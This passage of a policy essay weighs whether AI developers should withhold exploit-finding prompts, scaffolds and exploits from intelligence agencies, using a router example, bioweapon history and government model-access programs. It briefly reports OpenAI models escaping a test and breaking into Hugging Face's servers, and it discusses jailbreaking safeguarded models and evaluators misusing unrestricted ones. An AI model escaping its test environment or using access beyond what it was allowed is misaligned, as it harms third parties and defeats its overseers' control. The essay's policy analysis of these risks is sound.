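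As in the earlier experiments, reproducing a flaw meant causing a crash, which falls short of taking control of a computer. The stronger model reproduced 64.5% of ordinary flaws but only 29% of those that depend on two events happening at almost the same moment.

Pu and colleagues then took things away from the agent to see what it needed. This let them compare the value of their own method with the value of information about the flaw, which bears directly on what a developer should withhold.

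| What the researchers removed | Stronger model (56% before) | Weaker model (47% before) |
|---|---|---|
| General advice in the prompt on how to investigate | 50% | 46% |
| The tool for inspecting the running system | 55% | 47% |
| The programmers' note, leaving the code changes | 39% | 36% |

The first two losses are small enough to be due to chance. Removing the note hurt the agent's performance most, even though the agent could still see every line of code the programmers had changed. The note made little difference unless it mentioned a flaw, but even a bare acknowledgment helped. In this experiment, a few sentences of conclusion helped the agent more than the researchers' prompting advice did.

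This doesn't prove that a developer's prompts are worthless. The agent kept its detailed instructions for using tools, and reproducing a known flaw is easier than finding a new one. Good prompts and a good scaffold may matter more for finding new flaws. But an agency can use any prompts that work, so secrecy can stop offering protection long before the developer's own method becomes known.

Hints can also mislead. One patch and its note pointed to one part of the kernel's memory, but the flaw damaged another, and the agent failed in every setup to reproduce it. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) warns that a misleading description can lead an agent to look for a different defect. If a developer planted false hints in its report, they would also mislead the people protecting the routers.

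The descriptions and patch notes in these experiments usually indicated the kind of flaw and roughly where it was. None of the experiments tested a conclusion as vague as "the model can take over this type of router". The results are therefore good evidence about redacted reports that include such details, and weaker evidence about reports that give only a risk level.

### Rediscovery outside the laboratory

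By November 2026, AI systems could turn a public fix into an attack within hours. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri et al., 2026), a review whose authors include NIST researchers, cites two demonstrations. Claude Mythos Preview started from public patches and wrote exploits for web browsers within hours. GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, developed attacks on six Firefox releases using only information that was public when each came out.

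Lbath and colleagues found no clear sign in public records that real attacks now follow disclosure faster as a result, although one would expect them to. Among flaws that CISA listed as exploited within 90 days of publication, the typical delay was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Mandiant measured a sharp fall in the average time from patch to first attack, from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 5 days in 2023, but that was before AI was finding flaws in real software. Attackers may not yet be using these systems widely, or defenders may be keeping up. Neither set of figures is much evidence about intelligence agencies, which try to keep their attacks from being noticed and recorded.

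Rediscovery without any hint also seems to be getting easier. Lbath and colleagues quote an older estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7% of secretly held flaws each year, which implies about a 1.4% chance of rediscovery during a 90-day disclosure period. But in October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, within six weeks, and attackers tried to use it before the agreed publication date. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any flaw found with AI as already public. One case is not enough to estimate the new rate, but the number of people credited with finding flaws rose from 3,987 in the first ten months of 2025 to 10,326 in the same months of 2026, and with more people searching, two are more likely to find the same flaw.

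Searching is also getting cheaper. CyberScoop's *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (2026) reports that cheaper models can now do much of the work that once needed the best ones, and that users can afford to run them many times on the same problem. In XBOW's tests, GPT-5.5 attacked websites without seeing their source code and did better than the older GPT-5 did with it, so within about a year a better model had made up for not having the code.

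In the router example, if the cost of checking a component fell from $50 to $1, finding the flaw among all 10,000 components would cost about $5,000 on average, the same as the narrowed search at the old price. The developer would then gain much less by hiding the flaw's location from an agency.

### Weapons that written instructions could not reproduce

The history of biological weapons suggests the opposite, because skilled people have often failed to repeat a result even with full instructions. The main reason is that instructions can't fully convey tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire by doing something. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, argued from the history of the American and Soviet programs that gathering the necessary information and expertise did not guarantee a weapon. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book of the same name drew on extensive interviews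 with scientists from those programs and on archival documents.

Scientists at an institute in Russia designed the Soviet anthrax weapon, then sent detailed protocols and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The factory's staff couldn't make it until some of the designers came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the factory's equipment and local conditions took another three years of experiments. It took five years in all to produce the weapon, and the result differed from the original design. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, says that the Soviet smallpox weapon had similar problems.

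Some of the missing knowledge belongs to individuals, who may not realize that a particular habit makes their experiments work. Some belongs to a team and is largely lost when its members separate, and some lies in how an organization arranges its work. The article argues that AI can't simply supply all this, because its instructions are only text and a beginner can't tell which are wrong. UK AISI found that novices with AI were more likely to write a workable virus protocol. By the article's argument, this shows that they could produce better instructions, but not that they could carry them out.

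These cases are strong evidence that written methods can be insufficient, since the factory had far more information than a conclusion and belonged to the same government as the designers. They are weaker evidence about the future, because few weapons programs have left records that historians can study, and an AI system that watched someone work and corrected their mistakes might pass on more than a written protocol can. The factory also eventually succeeded, so the missing knowledge only delayed the weapon.

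Finding a method is much easier in software than in biology. An exploit is text, so anyone can run an exact copy without growing a living organism. Mistakes also show up quickly. In Pu and colleagues' experiment, the stronger model's successful attempts took about five versions of the test program and 12 minutes on average, whereas each failed batch of anthrax could set the work back by weeks. Hackers have tacit knowledge too, but a signals intelligence agency already employs people who have it.

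### When disclosure helps defenders more

Defenders also learn from a disclosure, so the decision depends on more than how fast an attacker could rediscover the method. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out a way to judge which side gains more. Attackers gain little if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, or if they can't understand and apply it. Defenders gain a lot if the disclosure leads to an effective fix that is easy to distribute, and very little if no such fix exists.

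Software flaws usually favor defenders by this standard. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to many computers at little cost. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand in buildings all over the world. Nuclear engineering favors defenders even less, since the design of a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help anyone build better shelters.

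Shevlane and Dafoe also argue that disclosure makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. This fits well with Fang and colleagues' experiment, in which the public descriptions greatly improved GPT-4's results but did not help the nine weaker models. The zone depends on what the developer discloses. A finished exploit helps even unskilled attackers, while an insight that only a few experts in the world could have had would also help highly capable agencies.

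A secret can be short-lived when many people are able to copy the work. In 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote convincing text, but at first held back the largest version because people might use it to mass-produce fake news. Later that year, two master's students built and published their own version to show that withholding it was futile. But they worked from OpenAI's research, and Shevlane and Dafoe point out that far fewer people could have come up with the original ideas than could rebuild the model from a paper.

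Attackers read published research. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes a June 2026 case in which an attacker had AI agents search security research for new techniques and test them against security products. Someone who publishes a technique can no longer assume that only specialists will notice it.

For the router, the argument applies differently to the flaw and to the method that found it. The manufacturer can repair the flaw, so describing it after the patch comes out probably helps defenders more than attackers, though many owners will be slow to install the patch. Lbath and colleagues cite Verizon's finding that organizations had fully dealt with only 26% of known exploited flaws in 2025. The method's prompts and scaffold would remain useful after the patch. Defenders could also use them to find flaws in other products, but they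 would have to repair every flaw they found, while an attacker needs only one.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security more often than publishing software flaws does, partly because AI often exploits social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. That reason doesn't apply to routers. Their framework also gives no weights for comparing harms and benefits, and it treats attackers and defenders as different people, whereas the NSA is both.

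They also reject the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing, because if every researcher reasoned that way, nobody would hold anything back. They want each researcher to ask what decision the whole field should make. This is a good reason for developers to agree on common rules, but a single developer dealing with one agency still has to consider how soon that agency could find the flaw itself. If the agency is likely to find it within days, withholding the details achieves little, and the developer should put more effort into getting the patch out.

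### How much time withholding gains

Withholding a method mainly delays its rediscovery by a well-staffed agency. The length of the delay depends on how skilled the agency is and how specific the conclusion is. The router example illustrates this, assuming the manufacturer needs 30 days to release a patch. The table assumes that a large team checks 100 components a day, a small team checks 20, and no check misses the flaw.

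| Team | Searching all 10,000 components | Searching 200 components |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 50 days on average, 30% chance of finding the flaw before the patch | 1 day on average, certain to find it |
| Small | 250 days on average, 6% chance of finding the flaw before the patch | 5 days on average, certain to find it |

With the vague conclusion, the patch will probably arrive before even a large agency team finds the flaw. With the specific one, both teams find the flaw well before the patch, though they still have to turn it into an exploit. The developer can't change the agency's skill, but it has some control over how specific the conclusion is, at least until other organizations' notices narrow the search further.

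A method stays secret for the least time when a patch or a detailed description of the flaw is already public. A capable agency can then probably build an exploit within hours or days, and withholding the developer's version mostly inconveniences defenders. An unpatched flaw in a named product may stay hidden for weeks if the conclusion doesn't point to a particular component, and longer if the flaw depends on precise timing. A warning about a broad class such as "network equipment" gives an agency so many places to look that the particular flaw could stay hidden for months, although the agency might find a different one first.

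A method that needs a new idea can stay secret longer, unless the key part is already public, as it was for Google's quantum circuits. For prompts and scaffolds, it is harder to predict how long the method would stay secret. An agency with good engineers and a comparable model may build something as effective within weeks, but a developer that had found an unusual way of working might keep its advantage for much longer.

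Methods that depend on physical skill take the longest to rediscover. The factory at Stepnogorsk needed years to make a weapon that the Soviet government had already designed, even with the designers' help. An agency that learned only that a model had helped someone produce a pathogen would have less information than the factory did. A state laboratory that already works with the same organism would need less time, and its staff are also the people most able to use any instructions the developer reveals.

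## What withholding achieves when an agency can test the model itself

An agency will rediscover the router exploit much faster if it can use the model that found it. American agencies can now test many advanced models, sometimes before release and without the usual safeguards. If they can do their own elicitation, withholding the developer's prompts may only make them repeat the developer's work.

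### The access American agencies have

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, has agreements with five developers. Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have let the government test models before release, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements in May 2026. NIST said at the time that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

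Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where the developer's staff may be unable to see what the testers ask. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through TRAINS, the interagency taskforce that includes the NSA. An NSA hacking specialist could therefore test an unrestricted model under an agreement the developer signed with a civilian office. NIST's announcement includes no rule against evaluators using what they learn in their own agencies' work. Later in May, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about the three new agreements and didn't explain why, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

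The June 2 executive order that created the vulnerability clearinghouse also gave the NSA a larger role. Section 3, as printed in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*.

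The agencies are to share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", a phrase the order doesn't define. Breaking Defense pointed out that a developer might never learn how its model scored. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, said a company can't refuse the label, though it can decline to hand over its model.

The order makes early access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and use. A developer could cite the word "use" when asking an agency not to carry out attacks with a model it was given to test. But the order doesn't require such a limit, and the government hasn't published the framework that would set the terms.

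A White House official said on August 3 that the framework for testing AI models was complete. The framework isn't classified, but the official reportedly said this didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit to obtain the framework. On August 4, officials showed it to selected companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported that companies outside the meeting might not volunteer because they knew too little about the terms. The White House still hadn't published the framework on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

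Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended the briefings. They told Axios that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, though it doesn't clearly define either condition. Agencies would keep the models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them and log who did. Officials from several agencies would take part in each review. The government would also share the models with other federal agencies and trusted companies, according to Techdirt's *Trump’s AI Framework Is So Bad* (2026).

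Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions as close to release as possible. If such a version already has its safeguards, reviewers would see less of what it can do than CAISI sees in a model without them. The logs could help keep testing separate from attacks, but only if someone outside the testing agency reads them.

The NSA had a powerful model before any of this was in place. In April, Axios reported that the agency was using Mythos Preview even though the Pentagon, which oversees it, had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". British signals intelligence had access too, through UK AISI, so an intelligence agency can get access to a model through a civilian testing institute. CISA, which defends civilian networks, did not yet have Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026).

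In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* noted that Kosiba didn't name any companies or reveal whether the agency had an unreleased model. "Access" could mean using a company's online service, running a copy on government computers, or receiving a model to test the security of classified networks. The article also cited a New York Times report, sourced to current and former officials, that the NSA was experimenting with Mythos to test the defenses of American military networks and to find out how well the model could identify weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones.

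### Four degrees of access

Suppose the developer tells an agency its judgment about the router, including the type of router, but withholds the prompts and the exploit. How much this withholding protects depends on what the agency can do with the model.

An agency without access to the model has to search for attack methods with other models, and it has many to choose from. Brigadier General Reid Novotny, the chief AI officer at US Cyber Command, told Axios that the command was building systems that could run any supplier's model, even "an open-source made-in-China model". A June directive encouraged defense and intelligence agencies to buy from a diverse group of suppliers, so that one developer's refusal wouldn't leave them without AI.

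Alternative models may be only months behind. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese open-weight model, released in June, had hacking abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. But Anthropic had announced the stronger Mythos Preview in April. If only the newest models can find the router flaw, an agency without one might have to wait months for an alternative that can. The developer's prompts and scaffold are especially worth protecting during that wait, because they might enable a weaker model to find the flaw.

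**Ordinary use.** An agency with a customer's account can use the model only with its safeguards in place, so it would first need a jailbreak. A skilled team could probably find one, as UK AISI's expert did even for a heavily defended model, but the developer might notice the attempts and close the account. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* warns that limits on requests can also prevent testers from making enough attempts for a reliable result. If the developer's method includes a jailbreak, withholding it protects more at this level of access than at any other.

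An agency testing a model with reduced safeguards doesn't need a jailbreak, so withholding one achieves nothing. The agency still lacks the prompts and the scaffold, which took weeks of work. *Expanding External Access* acknowledges that a malicious evaluator could use such a model to help with a cyberattack. Its remedies include accounts that expire, access limited to what each evaluator needs, and records of what evaluators do. The developer may be able to see that a tester has spent a week on router software if the model runs on the developer's own servers, but probably not if it runs in a classified environment.

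**Model weights.** An agency that holds the weights can train the model further, study its internal workings and test it as many times as its computers allow. The developer can't monitor this work or withdraw the model. Access through a company's service is easier to lose. An export-control dispute, for example, temporarily cut off parts of the NSA from Mythos 5. It is unclear whether agencies hold the weights of any closed American model. The "high-security environments" in the August framework might involve government copies, but Axios didn't report who would run those environments.

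| Access | What the agency can do about the router | What a withheld elicitation method protects | What a withheld exploit protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Search with other models | Techniques that might make a weaker model good enough | Routers, possibly for months |
| Ordinary use | Search after getting past the safeguards, at the risk of losing the account | Any jailbreak, and weeks of elicitation | Routers, probably for weeks |
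| Reduced safeguards | Search freely until the access ends | Weeks of elicitation | Routers, for about as long as the agency's own elicitation takes |
| Model weights | Retrain the model and search without limits | Training data and unusual techniques | Routers, for days or weeks |

The times in the table are rough estimates, and no published experiment has measured them. They apply if the agency knows which type of router to search, and a vaguer warning would lengthen them.

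### Does access make withholding pointless?

An official could argue that a developer has no good reason to withhold the exploit from an agency that can produce its own, because the agency will eventually have one anyway. Until then, the government pays to duplicate existing work, and its network staff wait longer to learn what an attack looks like.

The cost of repeating the work certainly wouldn't stop an intelligence agency. The developer's prompts succeeded in 35% of attempts, at $3,000 each. Suppose the agency's own prompts succeed only 5% of the time. To have at least a 90% chance of one working exploit, it would need 45 attempts instead of 6:

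1 − 0.95⁴⁵ ≈ 0.90, at a cost of $135,000

1 − 0.65⁶ ≈ 0.92, at a cost of $18,000

The developer's secrecy has cost the agency $117,000, plus a few weeks of staff time.

The delay matters more than the money. Suppose the agency receives the model and the warning on the day the manufacturer learns of the flaw, and the manufacturer needs 30 days to release a patch. If the agency spends three weeks on elicitation, as the developer did, and then succeeds quickly, it will have an exploit about nine days before the patch. If the developer had handed over the exploit on the first day, the agency could have used it for all 30. Withholding therefore cuts the time in which the agency could attack any router of this type by about 70%.

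This gain shrinks if the agency has a larger team or the manufacturer is slow to release a patch. If the patch took six months, the agency would still have more than five months to use an exploit it found itself. Many owners will also leave their routers unpatched, and the agency can attack those whether it found the exploit or received it. A developer that wants a longer delay can wait before telling the agency which router is affected, but then the agency's own network staff also learn of the danger later.

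A second reply is that withholding keeps the developer's best techniques from the agency. How much this matters depends on how good the techniques are. A scaffold as good as UK AISI's best one could save an agency a lot of computing. But Pu and colleagues' agent did almost as well without their general advice on how to investigate, so an agency might lose little by writing its own prompts for one router. A good method would be more useful over time, because the agency could use it on hundreds of products and on later models.

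People can also carry techniques into an agency. If Anthropic engineers went to the NSA to adapt Mythos, as the Financial Times reported, they brought practical knowledge that no redacted report would contain, much as the designers of the Soviet anthrax weapon brought theirs to Stepnogorsk. A developer that withholds its prompts but lends its engineers should decide beforehand which techniques they may use at the agency, because otherwise the redactions protect very little.

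The third reply is that withholding affects who is responsible for the exploit. If NSA officials find it themselves, they have chosen the target and spent public money on the search, and Congress can ask them to justify both decisions. A developer that hands over a finished exploit has supplied a weapon against a particular product that it knows ordinary offices depend on. Kosiba said that people at the NSA would check that its use of AI complied with the law, but a developer might not want to assist even a legal attack.

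It is fair to object that this distinction doesn't help the owner of a hacked router, and that the developer did supply the model. But an agency can use a model to repair software as well as to attack it, whereas once the manufacturer has its own copy of an exploit for an unpatched router, the agency's copy is mostly useful for attack. The argument from responsibility gives the developer a reason not to take part in an attack, but it doesn't show that withholding the exploit will prevent one.

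A developer that wants to prevent attacks would need to limit how the agency uses the model itself. Anthropic tried to do this when it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by labeling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. A federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action, and according to Defense One, the NSA obtained exceptions from the company. Use limits are therefore possible, but a developer may have to defend them in court, and they can have exceptions that outsiders can't see.

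Developers may also find it hard to refuse access. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government's program is voluntary in name only. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's two newest models off the market. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The administration can reply that its order rules out mandatory licensing and that it lifted the controls on June 30. But a company that watched these events might well agree to early access it would otherwise have refused. It would then have more reason to withhold its written attack methods, since they might be the only thing it still could.

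Access to the model also weakens the agency's case for receiving the attack method. One of the best reasons for sharing the prompts was that the agency could use them to check the finding. If it has access to the model with reduced safeguards, it can run its own test instead, as O'Brien and colleagues proposed.

The agency may fail to reproduce the result and wrongly conclude that the model is safe. *Expanding External Access* reports that UK AISI and another evaluator each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the router's developer needed three weeks for elicitation alone. The developer can reduce this risk by giving the agency enough time and telling it how much effort the original test took. If the agency still can't reproduce the result, a CAISI evaluator could watch the developer repeat the test without taking a copy of the prompts.

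### When the public loses the conclusions

So far the developer has withheld the method from an agency that wanted it, but since June 2026 agencies have also been telling the public less of what they learn. The Wall Street Journal reported that month that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the executive order. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing the results within the government, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarized the Journal's story. Agencies could then have an unrestricted model, the attacks they had developed with it and the test results, while a hospital's network manager might not learn that the model was dangerous.

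The administration's reasons concern security. The Journal linked the pause to growing worry that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) criticizes the order but accepts that there is a security reason to classify the benchmark. An adversary who saw the benchmark could work out which exploits the government can and can't detect. Even a conclusion without supporting details can point attackers to a weakly protected model.

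These are good reasons to hide test tasks and attack methods, but weaker reasons to hide every result. CAISI published a conclusion without a method when it released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 17, more than a month after the reported halt. NIST's public summary described how the model compared with American ones and reported that its safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits, but included no attack prompts.

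That assessment also makes the security explanation for the halt look incomplete. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and get around its safeguards, so the assessment pointed attackers to a model they could use. Publishing it was still defensible, since attackers could find the model anyway and businesses needed to know its weaknesses. But publishing a risk level for a closed American model would probably help attackers less, because its developer can control who uses it. The government may be protecting companies' confidential information, or it may prefer to publicize the faults of Chinese products.

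Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, asked the Commerce Department in an August letter why officials had blocked CAISI's reports. He cited another exception to the halt, a July assessment by CAISI and UK AISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3. He also mentioned press reports that CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Those results seem unlikely to help anyone carry out a cyberattack.

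Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, had asked the White House in a June 26 letter to let CAISI continue its work and publish "to the extent possible". He agreed with the administration's aim of securing critical infrastructure and praised the NSA's expertise, but argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. His request is compatible with withholding attack methods, since CAISI could publish a risk level and a success rate while the NSA kept the benchmark secret.

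Other critics make a similar distinction. Neil Chilson, Koopman's colleague at the Abundance Institute, told The Daily Signal in August that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none "to hide how the program works". Protect Democracy asked the court for the framework's text, its participants and the rules for granting access, but not the classified tests or thresholds. It argued that independent evaluators can't tell whether the government tests for the problems they are working on.

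The complaint contrasts this with what happened after OpenAI's models escaped a test in July and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report within about six weeks. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published their own analysis based on about 1,300 records of the models' activity. The reports show that organizations can quickly publish a lot about a dangerous event, but OpenAI was explaining a known incident, while the government would be describing tests it hopes to use again.

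Secrecy also makes it hard to judge what the government does with a finding. Five members of the U.S. Senate (2026), including Mark Warner, wrote to the administration on August 3 about the export controls on Anthropic's models. According to the letter, the government had cited an undisclosed security concern, which later accounts described as a narrow jailbreak finding. Outsiders could not judge whether that jailbreak was serious enough to justify shutting down both models worldwide, just as they could not check Warner's own claim about classified systems. The senators asked how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an ability that creates unacceptable risk, and whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking.

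The public can still learn some conclusions from other sources. Transformer reported that the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. It took this as a sign that UK AISI was better at finding them. But CAISI may have found weaknesses that nobody published, and outsiders can't tell while its reports are on hold.

By November, CAISI had no permanent director, and two former officials said anonymously that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that some critics feared the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others thought the change could bring the unit more influence and money. The story cites no examples of altered findings.

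The halt means the router's developer can no longer assume that telling CAISI will lead to a public warning. If it wants network owners outside the government to know that models can now take over such routers, it may have to publish that judgment itself once a patch is ready. A score on the NSA's classified benchmark would probably have to stay secret, but the developer could publish the results of its own tests unless it had accepted nondisclosure terms that prevent this. The unpublished framework may contain such terms, so a developer should check before it agrees to early access.
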